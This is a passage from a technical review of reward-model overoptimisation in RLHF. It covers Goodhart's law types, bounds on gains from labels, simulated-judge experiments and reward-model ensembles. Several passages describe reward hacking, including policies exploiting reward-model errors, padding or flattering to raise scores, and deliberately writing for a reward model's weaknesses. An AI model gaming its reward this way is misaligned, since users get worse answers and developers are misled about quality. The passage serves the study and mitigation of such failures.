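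The two papers may disagree less than they appear to. The Google DeepMind method collects labels for uncertain pairs but trains the policy largely on pairs that the reward model ranks far apart. DPO has to train the policy on the same pairs that were labeled. An uncertain pair may teach a reward model something new while teaching a policy little about what a better answer looks like. If so, keeping a separate reward model makes active selection more useful. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

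*Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends training a reward model on pairs with moderate differences in reward, spread widely over the kinds of answer the model might see. The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why large differences can be less useful. If the reward model is already 99% sure which answer will win, a label confirming that prediction barely changes the model. Two nearly identical answers also give the model little to learn from. The paper reports better results than other selection methods across several open-weight models and datasets.

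The best rule may also depend on how many labels are available. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a tournament-style method worked best with few labels, while a different ranking method was better when labels were almost unlimited.

Another approach is to change what the policy explores. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the policy a bonus for the kinds of comparison that earlier labels had covered poorly. After three rounds, its win rate on prompts like those in training, again judged by a reward model, was 74.1%, against 72.5% for ordinary DPO with fresh labels. The gain is useful but far from a tenfold saving in labels.

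In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then response pairs for which its implied preference was strongest, to find cases where it was confidently wrong. With GPT-4 as the judge and models of about one billion parameters, this raised win rates by 1–6% on average, though the gain may not carry over to newer models.

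*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection again on newer models of up to seven billion parameters, with several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges, and found no consistent advantage over random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned so much that almost any sample of their own answers is informative enough. Selection did help with Gemma-2B, the weakest model, when the goal was harmlessness. Some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities, lowering benchmark accuracy by about 10 points on average with one judge, while runs with selected pairs caused no loss. The study tested only one selection method, so it does not rule out gains from the ensemble that worked at Google DeepMind.

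Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. If an AI judge provides labels for less than a cent each, this extra computation could easily cost more than the labels it saves. With human experts, though, even a modest reduction in the number of labels could pay for the computation, and lengthening a one-minute cycle to 20 minutes would hardly matter to a team that waits a day for its labels.

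## Theory of why the proxy's error grows under pressure

The reward model will overrate some outputs and underrate others, however carefully a developer chooses which pairs to label. Training and best-of-n both favour outputs with high scores, so they select overrated outputs more often than they would by chance. The proxy error therefore grows with optimisation pressure even if the reward model is right on average. Whether the gold reward also falls depends on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes.

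### Independent noise

In the simplest model, an output's proxy reward is its gold reward plus random noise:

proxy = gold + noise

Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and noise, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If an output has a proxy reward of 3, the gold reward and the noise each contribute 1.5 on average, because they have the same distribution. The same reasoning applies to any score, so on average half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward.

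A reward model this noisy is still useful, because it scores the better of two random outputs higher 75% of the time. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected proxy score of the output selected by best-of-n is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| Draws | KL divergence | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 2.18 | 1.09 |
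| 100 | 3.6 nats | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The proxy error equals the gold reward in every row, so it grows from 1.09 to 2.72, but the outputs keep improving.

For other variances, Gao and colleagues give the real share of the gain as Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, only a quarter of the gain is real, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. Since the gold reward fell in their experiments, they concluded that something other than this kind of noise was responsible. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that even if the gold reward is not normal, more draws never lower its expected value when the noise is independent and log-concave. Log-concave distributions include the normal distribution and others whose tails shrink at least exponentially.

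*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, regards this as the easiest failure to beat, using Bayesian statistics. Here the Bayesian correction halves every score. This makes the predictions accurate on average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n would pick the same output. The correction helps with selection only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 1 predicts a gold reward of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 predicts 2.0, so the output with the lower score is the better choice.

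### Four types of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table applies them to a reward model that favours long answers, an example Gao and colleagues use for two of the four.

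| Type | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | Some long answers score too high because of noisy labels |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship fails | Longer answers were better up to a point, but the policy goes far past it |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not affect what made it track the goal | Informative answers tended to be long, so the policy adds padding |
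| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends | A policy deliberately writes for the reward model's weaknesses |

The noise model covers only regressional failures. Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to look similar in their experiments, with the gold reward rising more slowly than the proxy reward, and they attributed most of the eventual decline in gold reward to extremal failures. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to cause adversarial failures, and warned that their fitted curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate a reward model.

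### Outputs unlike the labelled ones

A reward model can fit its labels closely and still fail outside their range. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a gold reward of 2L − L²/4, which peaks at 400 words. If the labelled answers are all 100 to 300 words long and the reward model learns the straight line L + 0.83, its predictions keep rising past 400 words while the gold reward falls.

| Words | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
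|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| 300 | 3.75 | 3.83 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| 600 | 3.00 | 6.83 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 8.83 |

At the three labelled lengths, the proxy is off by less than 0.2 and ranks every pair correctly. Testing it on more answers of the same lengths would not reveal the problem. But a policy that learns to write 800 words gets the highest proxy reward in the table and the lowest gold reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where the curve is too slight to notice in the observed range. In their other kind of extremal failure, the relationship itself changes, as when an instrument underestimates wind speeds above those it was designed for.

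Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what optimisation will do. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can have a small error on pairs and a large squared error in its scores, or the reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that comparisons leave the reward model underdetermined outside the range they cover. More labels on answers of 100 to 300 words would therefore not help much, and a few labels on 600-word answers would help more than thousands on short ones.

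The gold reward can also peak and fall when both rewards are straight lines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this geometrically. Suppose that

gold = 2 × accuracy − flattery

proxy = 2 × accuracy + flattery

and that accuracy cannot exceed 1. If accuracy and flattery both start at 0, the steepest route up the proxy adds two units of accuracy for each unit of flattery. The gold reward rises to 1.5 by the time accuracy reaches its limit. After that, only flattery can raise the proxy, and each extra point of proxy reward costs a point of gold reward. With flattery at 3.5, the proxy has reached 5.5 and the gold reward has fallen to −1.5, below its starting value. More pressure makes a decline more likely because the policy has more chance of reaching such a limit.

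### Features the proxy leaves out

In that example the proxy had the wrong sign on flattery. A proxy can also cause harm by merely ignoring a feature, if that feature competes with others for limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and an optimiser whose proxy includes only some of them. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. So if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

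Their example is a content feed whose value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the four values start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy could at first improve the feed, for example by moving all four values to 5, for a total of 20. But when the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement quality are each 7.07, and diversity and community well-being are zero. The proxy has risen from 4 to 14.1, while the total has fallen from 16 to 14.1.

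The loss is limited here because no value can be negative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any incomplete proxy, the loss can become arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for this indefinitely. As remedies, they suggest limiting the optimiser's side effects and letting the person revise the proxy as the world changes.

RLHF only partly fits the theoretical model. A labeller who has one minute to compare two answers may not check their sources, so the labels may contain little information about accuracy. If checking facts takes up some of the policy's limited reasoning or answer length, training could reduce it in favour of a more pleasing style. However, the reward model reads the whole answer and may learn features that correlate with accuracy, and developers stop training long before the limit the theorem describes.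 *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which catastrophic outcomes are possible for many kinds of alignment test. Estimating how probable these outcomes are requires an assumption about which proxies training tends to produce.

### Heavy-tailed error

Rare but enormous errors can also make the KL penalty ineffective. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

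For example, suppose the probability of an error greater than t is 1/t³. An error greater than 1,000 then occurs in one output in a billion. If a policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If the errors are greater than a million, producing them in just one output in 100,000 gives the same increase, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The gold reward barely changes because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. If the error were instead normally distributed with variance 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

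If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and outputs can be arbitrarily good, then in theory weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. The shape of the tail therefore matters more than the average size of the error.

Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it cannot make any output more than n times as probable. Raising a one-in-a-billion output to 1% would take at least ten million draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of reward distributions. It can still lose what it has gained. For a gold reward with a fixed maximum and independent error, Gui and colleagues show what happens as the number of draws increases:

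- With normal error, the gold reward approaches its maximum.
- With Laplace error, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off above the average of a single draw.
- With Student's t error, which has heavy tails, it returns to the average of a single draw.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar contrast. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the gold reward's, the proxy and the gold reward are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

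The decline can come too late for a test to detect. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors drawn from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, caused no decline within 512 draws, although in theory one must eventually occur. With 64 draws, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. If the reward model fails only in the top 0.01%, a developer would need thousands of draws per prompt to notice.

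Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, although the results for random strings were less clear. They also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Still, the tests give no reason to think that heavy tails caused the declines already observed.

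### Error that depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspect that those declines came from error that depends on the gold reward. In their example, the gold reward is normal with variance 1. The reward model has no error on outputs whose gold reward is below −1 or above 1, and normal error with variance 4 on outputs in between. The error averages zero at every level of gold reward, and none of the distributions have heavy tails.

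Good outputs score above 6 on merit about once in a billion draws, while middling outputs do so through error about once in 800. Harder selection therefore lowers the average gold reward, from 0.74 among outputs scoring above 1 to 0.32 among those scoring above 4. Kwa and colleagues give zero as the limit under ever harder selection. With their distributions the limit is 1, because selection through error still favours the best of the middling outputs, but in either case the policy never finds the outstanding ones.

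Best-of-n does worse if the reward model is noisiest on bad outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal error whose variance depends on quality, best-of-n selects outputs at the quality level with the greatest variance as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than choosing at random. In one simulated case where the gold reward fell, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. This could happen in RLHF if strange, bad outputs are rare in the labelled data, because the reward model would then have little basis for scoring them.

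Such failures seem uncommon in best-of-n. Gui and colleagues tested several starting policies and reward models on real answers to tasks with checkable results and found few declines, all in code generation. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it can move much further from the starting policy.

### Proxies that work only near the starting policy

People usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the situations they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition by requiring the proxy and gold rewards to correlate only on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the starting policy. On other behaviour, the two can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower gold reward than the base policy's. This is a stricter test than overoptimisation, which only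 requires the gold reward to fall from its peak.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop there for long, so the original data contained no sign that the correlation could break down this way.

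Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement the correlation guarantees. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, and a correlation of r,

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average factor by which the trained policy's outputs have become more probable, minus 1. The derivation splits the proxy into a part proportional to the gold reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the starting policy. The trained policy can raise the standardised remainder by at most √χ². The bound assumes that the remainder rises by this maximum and attributes only the rest of the proxy gain to the gold reward.

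In the noise model, the correlation r is 0.71. With four draws, the proxy gain is 1.03 standard deviations and χ² is 1.29, so the guaranteed gold gain is 0.32, although the actual gain is 0.73. With 16 draws, the guarantee is negative, while the actual gain has risen to 1.25. The guarantee becomes negative this soon because it relies on the correlation alone, which can be the same whether the proxy's error is harmless noise or something a policy can exploit, as with the blocked on-ramp.

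Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. If an output becomes 1,000 times as probable, KL divergence counts the logarithm of that factor, about 6.9, while χ² divergence counts the full 1,000. In their language-model test, where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, the starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the penalties was small compared with the benefit of using either.

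KL divergence does limit how much the proxy's average error can change if the error is bounded. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that when the error always lies in a range of width w, its average can change by at most w·√(KL/2). For errors between −1 and 1, the average can therefore change by at most 1 after 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the bound reaches 2, the full width of the range, so it no longer rules anything out. OpenAI reported a much larger KL for summarisation, roughly 10 nats.

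### How much M comparisons can buy

The results so far take the proxy as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much gold reward any policy can gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. In their model, there is a large set of possible responses with independent, normally distributed gold rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the policy can then use the labels in any way. Its average gain Δ over a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

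Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget and the labels each impose a ceiling, and the lower one applies.

To derive the KL ceiling, start with a standard inequality that limits how far a change of distribution can move an average. For any positive number t and a response with gold reward R,

tΔ ≤ K + log E[exp(t(R − μ))]

where the average is over the starting policy. For normal rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

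Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). A gain of one standard deviation therefore requires at least 0.5 nats, two require at least 2, and three require at least 4.5. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) had already studied such square-root limits, including how a proxy's overestimates reduce the gold gain, but did not relate them to the number of labels.

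The labels limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which an average of at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can return the best relevant response that appears in the labels. Let Z be the amount by which its reward exceeds μ, or zero if it does not. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the relevant labelled responses, so

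E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

Since t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side,

Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the KL bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

If 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the ceiling is 3.26 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45 with a million. At $1 per label, this 37% increase would cost the developer an extra $990,000.

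In practice, the KL budget should grow only with log M. Ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more nats, and twice as many justify about 0.7. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one cannot increase the gain. This rule is more useful for changing a budget than for setting the first one, because developers do not know p.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the upper bound. With M comparisons, they take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and choose the highest-ranked relevant response that the KL budget allows. For example, 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 responses. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels reduce the gain but do not change how it grows.

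### Why the theorem gives a plateau

The proxy in this construction is the posterior mean, the expected gold reward of each response given all the labels. Its average error is therefore zero for any policy that relies only on those labels, however hard the policy optimises. A larger KL budget never lowers the best attainable proxy reward or the gold reward. Once the policy has used all the information in the labels, the gold reward levels off. Aouad and colleagues warn that exceeding the budget risks overoptimisation, but in their theorem the extra budget neither raises nor lowers the gold reward.

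The gold reward declines only if the proxy is wrong in ways the data do not reveal. The posterior mean gives every unlabelled response the same average score, so optimisation does not favour any of them over the others. A neural reward model gives them different scores, including high scores for some bad ones, such as the 800-word answer. The gold reward may then peak before the KL divergence reaches log(pM), so a developer should treat the rule as an upper limit, not a safe target.

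Even a Bayesian reward model can make such mistakes if it is built on a wrong assumption about how people choose. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when labellers pay limited attention and sometimes fall back on default choices, the same comparison data can fit many different rewards, depending on what one assumes about attention and defaults. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model can identify the right one. For instance, if hurried labellers tend to choose the more confident answer, the data may look the same as if they valued confidence.

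### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, which means that a label on one answer contains no information about a similar answer. Developers fit reward models because labels do generalise. If the gold reward were a weighted sum of 50 known features, enough comparisons would determine the weights, and the reward model could then rank answers that nobody had labelled. The KL budget would still limit the gain, but the logarithmic limit from the labels would disappear. The theorem represents generalisation only roughly, through p. However, Aouad and colleagues found that the square root of log M fitted well in their experiments with a simulated judge, so the formula may describe real reward models even though its proof leaves out how they learn.

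The assumption that rewards are normally distributed matters less. Both upper bounds still hold for other distributions if the upper tail is no heavier than a normal one. Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts and found that the gold scores were skewed towards low values, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. This suggests that outstanding answers are rarer than the normal model predicts, so the real bounds may be somewhat lower. If rare answers were far better than the rest, policies could exceed both bounds.

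The assumption that the developer chooses all pairs in advance does not hold for iterated RLHF, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive choice to future work. Within their model, adaptive choice would not raise the upper bound. Labels give no information about a response until it has been compared, so the developer cannot use them to select better-than-average responses to add. Adaptive choice would only make the bound easier to approach. With noiseless labels, for example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 responses if the developer compares every pair, but about 1,000 if a sorting algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier results.

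The theorem therefore leaves out the main reason to collect on-policy labels. When a policy has drifted to 800-word answers, new comparisons can show that people dislike them and correct a reward model that overrates them. The proxy in the theorem has no such error for new labels to correct.

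## Experiments with a simulated judge

Where the gold reward peaks depends on the mistakes of the particular reward model, so developers have to measure it. Measuring it with human judges is expensive. Two versions of a policy may differ by only a few percentage points in how often people prefer their answers, and estimating one such rate to within two points takes about 2,400 judgements. A study of ten reward models with 20 measurements each would need 480,000 judgements, or $480,000 at $1 each, and varying the policy or the training method would require more.

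Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the human. Most later work on overoptimisation has copied their design:

1. A large reward model trained on real human choices supplies the gold reward.
2. The starting policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model labels the one it scores higher as better.
3. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
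4. They optimise against the proxy and score the resulting answers with both models.

The gold model in the original study had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that preceded ChatGPT. The proxies ranged from three million to three billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers set aside 10,000 of them for testing.

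Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model, which took about 700 GPU hours. At $1 per judgement, having people score the same 12.5 million answers would have cost $12.5 million.

### Two curves for the gold reward

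Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed a simple curve for each method of optimisation. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold reward. For best-of-n,

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d)

Researchers fit the positive coefficients α and β to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the outputs improve at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce the gains from further optimisation.

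Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these values into the curves gives the height of each peak. The coefficients in the table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
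|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Illustrative α and β | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 54.6 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |

With these numbers, the gold reward from best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 draws. At 60,000 draws it is 1.16, only 7% below the peak, so a developer who drew that many would waste a lot of computation but lose little gold reward.

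The peak for reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to β, which appears inside an exponential. If β falls by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, the peak moves from 55 to 106 nats and the gold reward there rises from 1.48 to 1.86. A small error in estimating β therefore causes a large error in the predicted peak. But the curve is flat near the top, so whatever the coefficients, a run that stops at half the ideal KL divergence still gets 95% of the best gold reward, and one that stops at twice the ideal gets 92%.

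The best evidence for the best-of-n curve is that its formula predicted later results well. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and then tested it on up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning curve is weaker. They chose its formula after seeing all the data and tested it only by fitting the early part of each run and extrapolating to the rest. That formula also cannot be right near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

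A developer can't use either formula to find the peak from the proxy reward alone, because the coefficients come from measurements of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues also tried to find a formula for the proxy reward, with little success. At most, a developer could buy human judgements of a few early versions of the policy and extrapolate, which is cheaper than testing the policy throughout training.

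Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL divergence. At the same proxy reward, reinforcement learning at first gave a lower gold reward than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the greatest reward any method could reach at each level of KL divergence. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit, while reinforcement learning and DPO fell well short. Reinforcement learning's extra KL divergence thus mostly reflects inefficient training and does not by itself mean that a policy has exploited the reward model more.

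### What changes the peak

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Averaged over several sizes, the loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so collecting new labels helped more than reusing old ones. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation.

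The threshold of 2,000 labels may not apply elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed as many labels as smaller ones to pass it, but they mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Ziegler and colleagues trained good policies for simple stylistic tasks with 5,000 human labels, so the minimum for an easy task cannot be very high.

**Size of the reward model.** Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. With a larger reward model, the policy therefore improved at about the same rate at first but kept improving for longer.

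Gao and colleagues also suspected, and found weak evidence, that two reward models with the same loss on test comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and the number of labels used to train them. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were. Test loss may help a developer choose between a small reward model and a large one, but it is too crude a measure for choosing between nearly identical ones.

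**Size of the policy.** Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and six billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model's mistakes much sooner. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same proxy error. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. The comparison covered only two sizes, both far smaller than current models, so it is weak evidence about what happens as policies improve.

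In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The proxy reward was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a developer who can measure the gold reward during training could stop at its peak instead of using a penalty. Without that measurement, the developer has to guess how strong to make the penalty, which is no easier than guessing when to stop.

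**Label noise.** Gao and colleagues' judge never made random mistakes. Coste and colleagues found it hard to see any decline within 12,500 draws when they used perfect labels, but it became visible when they reversed 25% of the labels, about the rate at which human labellers disagree. Overoptimisation is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for best-of-n with a few dozen draws unless the reward model is very poor.

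### How the peak grows with the number of labels

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more labels, and Aouad and colleagues looked for one using much newer models. Their judge was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A policy with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt.

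They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. Their theorem predicts that this peak grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The table shows how much of the variation in the peak each of four formulas explains (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

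| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

√log M fits only slightly better than log M for the smallest proxy and slightly worse with noisy labels, and neither difference is statistically significant. The evidence for the square root comes from the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, where √log M fits significantly better.

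The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6. Plotted against log M, the √log M curve differs from a straight line through its endpoints by at most about 4% of the total rise. Distinguishing the formulas clearly would take far more labels, or measurements with very little noise.

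The difference between √log M and log M hardly matters to a developer deciding how many labels to buy. Suppose the peak gold reward has risen by one unit between 600 and 300,000 labels. Doubling the number to 600,000 would add 0.09 units if √log M is right and 0.11 if log M is right. At $1 per label, the extra labels would cost $300,000. The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, which would have made large purchases much more worthwhile.

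A threshold at 2,000 labels would have made the start of the curve flat and the fit poor. The curve has no flat stretch there, which suggests that the threshold came from a weakness in the 2022 models or their training.

The design may understate how much a small number of labels can do. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest set covered only two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore reflects the benefits of both more labels and more varied prompts. A developer with a budget for 600 labels would do better to spread them over hundreds of prompts, and might then get better results from those 600 and smaller gains from adding more.

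The peak is also a best case, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy. A developer without that information would often choose a worse n and get a lower gold reward from the same labels.

Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 answers to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. But they did not train a policy, and a trained policy may give high-scoring answers that the starting policy would never produce in 8,192 attempts.

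### Ensembles of reward models

More labels make the proxy more accurate, but a developer can also try to get more out of the labels already bought. One way is to train several reward models on the same labels and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five, which differed only in their random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

- The mean of the five scores.
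- The worst case, which is the lowest of the five.
- The uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, while another gets four scores of 1 and one of 7. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2.0, because of the single score of 7. The first has the higher worst-case score, 2 to 1. It also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus half the variance. The first answer has no variance and stays at 2, while the second has a variance of 5.76 and falls to −0.68.

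With these two cautious rules, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation in best-of-n even at 12,500 draws. With 25% of labels reversed, the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Averaging the models' scores improved the result by a similar amount but led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Most of the benefit came from the first four models, so a very large ensemble would probably add little.

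In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which constrained the policy so much that the final gold reward was considerably lower. The ensemble helped even when the proxy was almost as large as the policy, so it is useful alongside a larger reward model as well as being an alternative that needs less compute.

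Ensembles require extra computation rather than extra labels. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by giving a single network three output layers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter judge, this network did about as well as three separate reward models.

All of these ensembles began from one pretrained model, so their members may have shared many mistakes, as Gleave and Irving had suspected of their own ensemble. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes. They then trained each model five times on human preference labels, so that they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

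Scores have no natural zero, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than another does, which would make the lowest score meaningless. To prevent this, the researchers added a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

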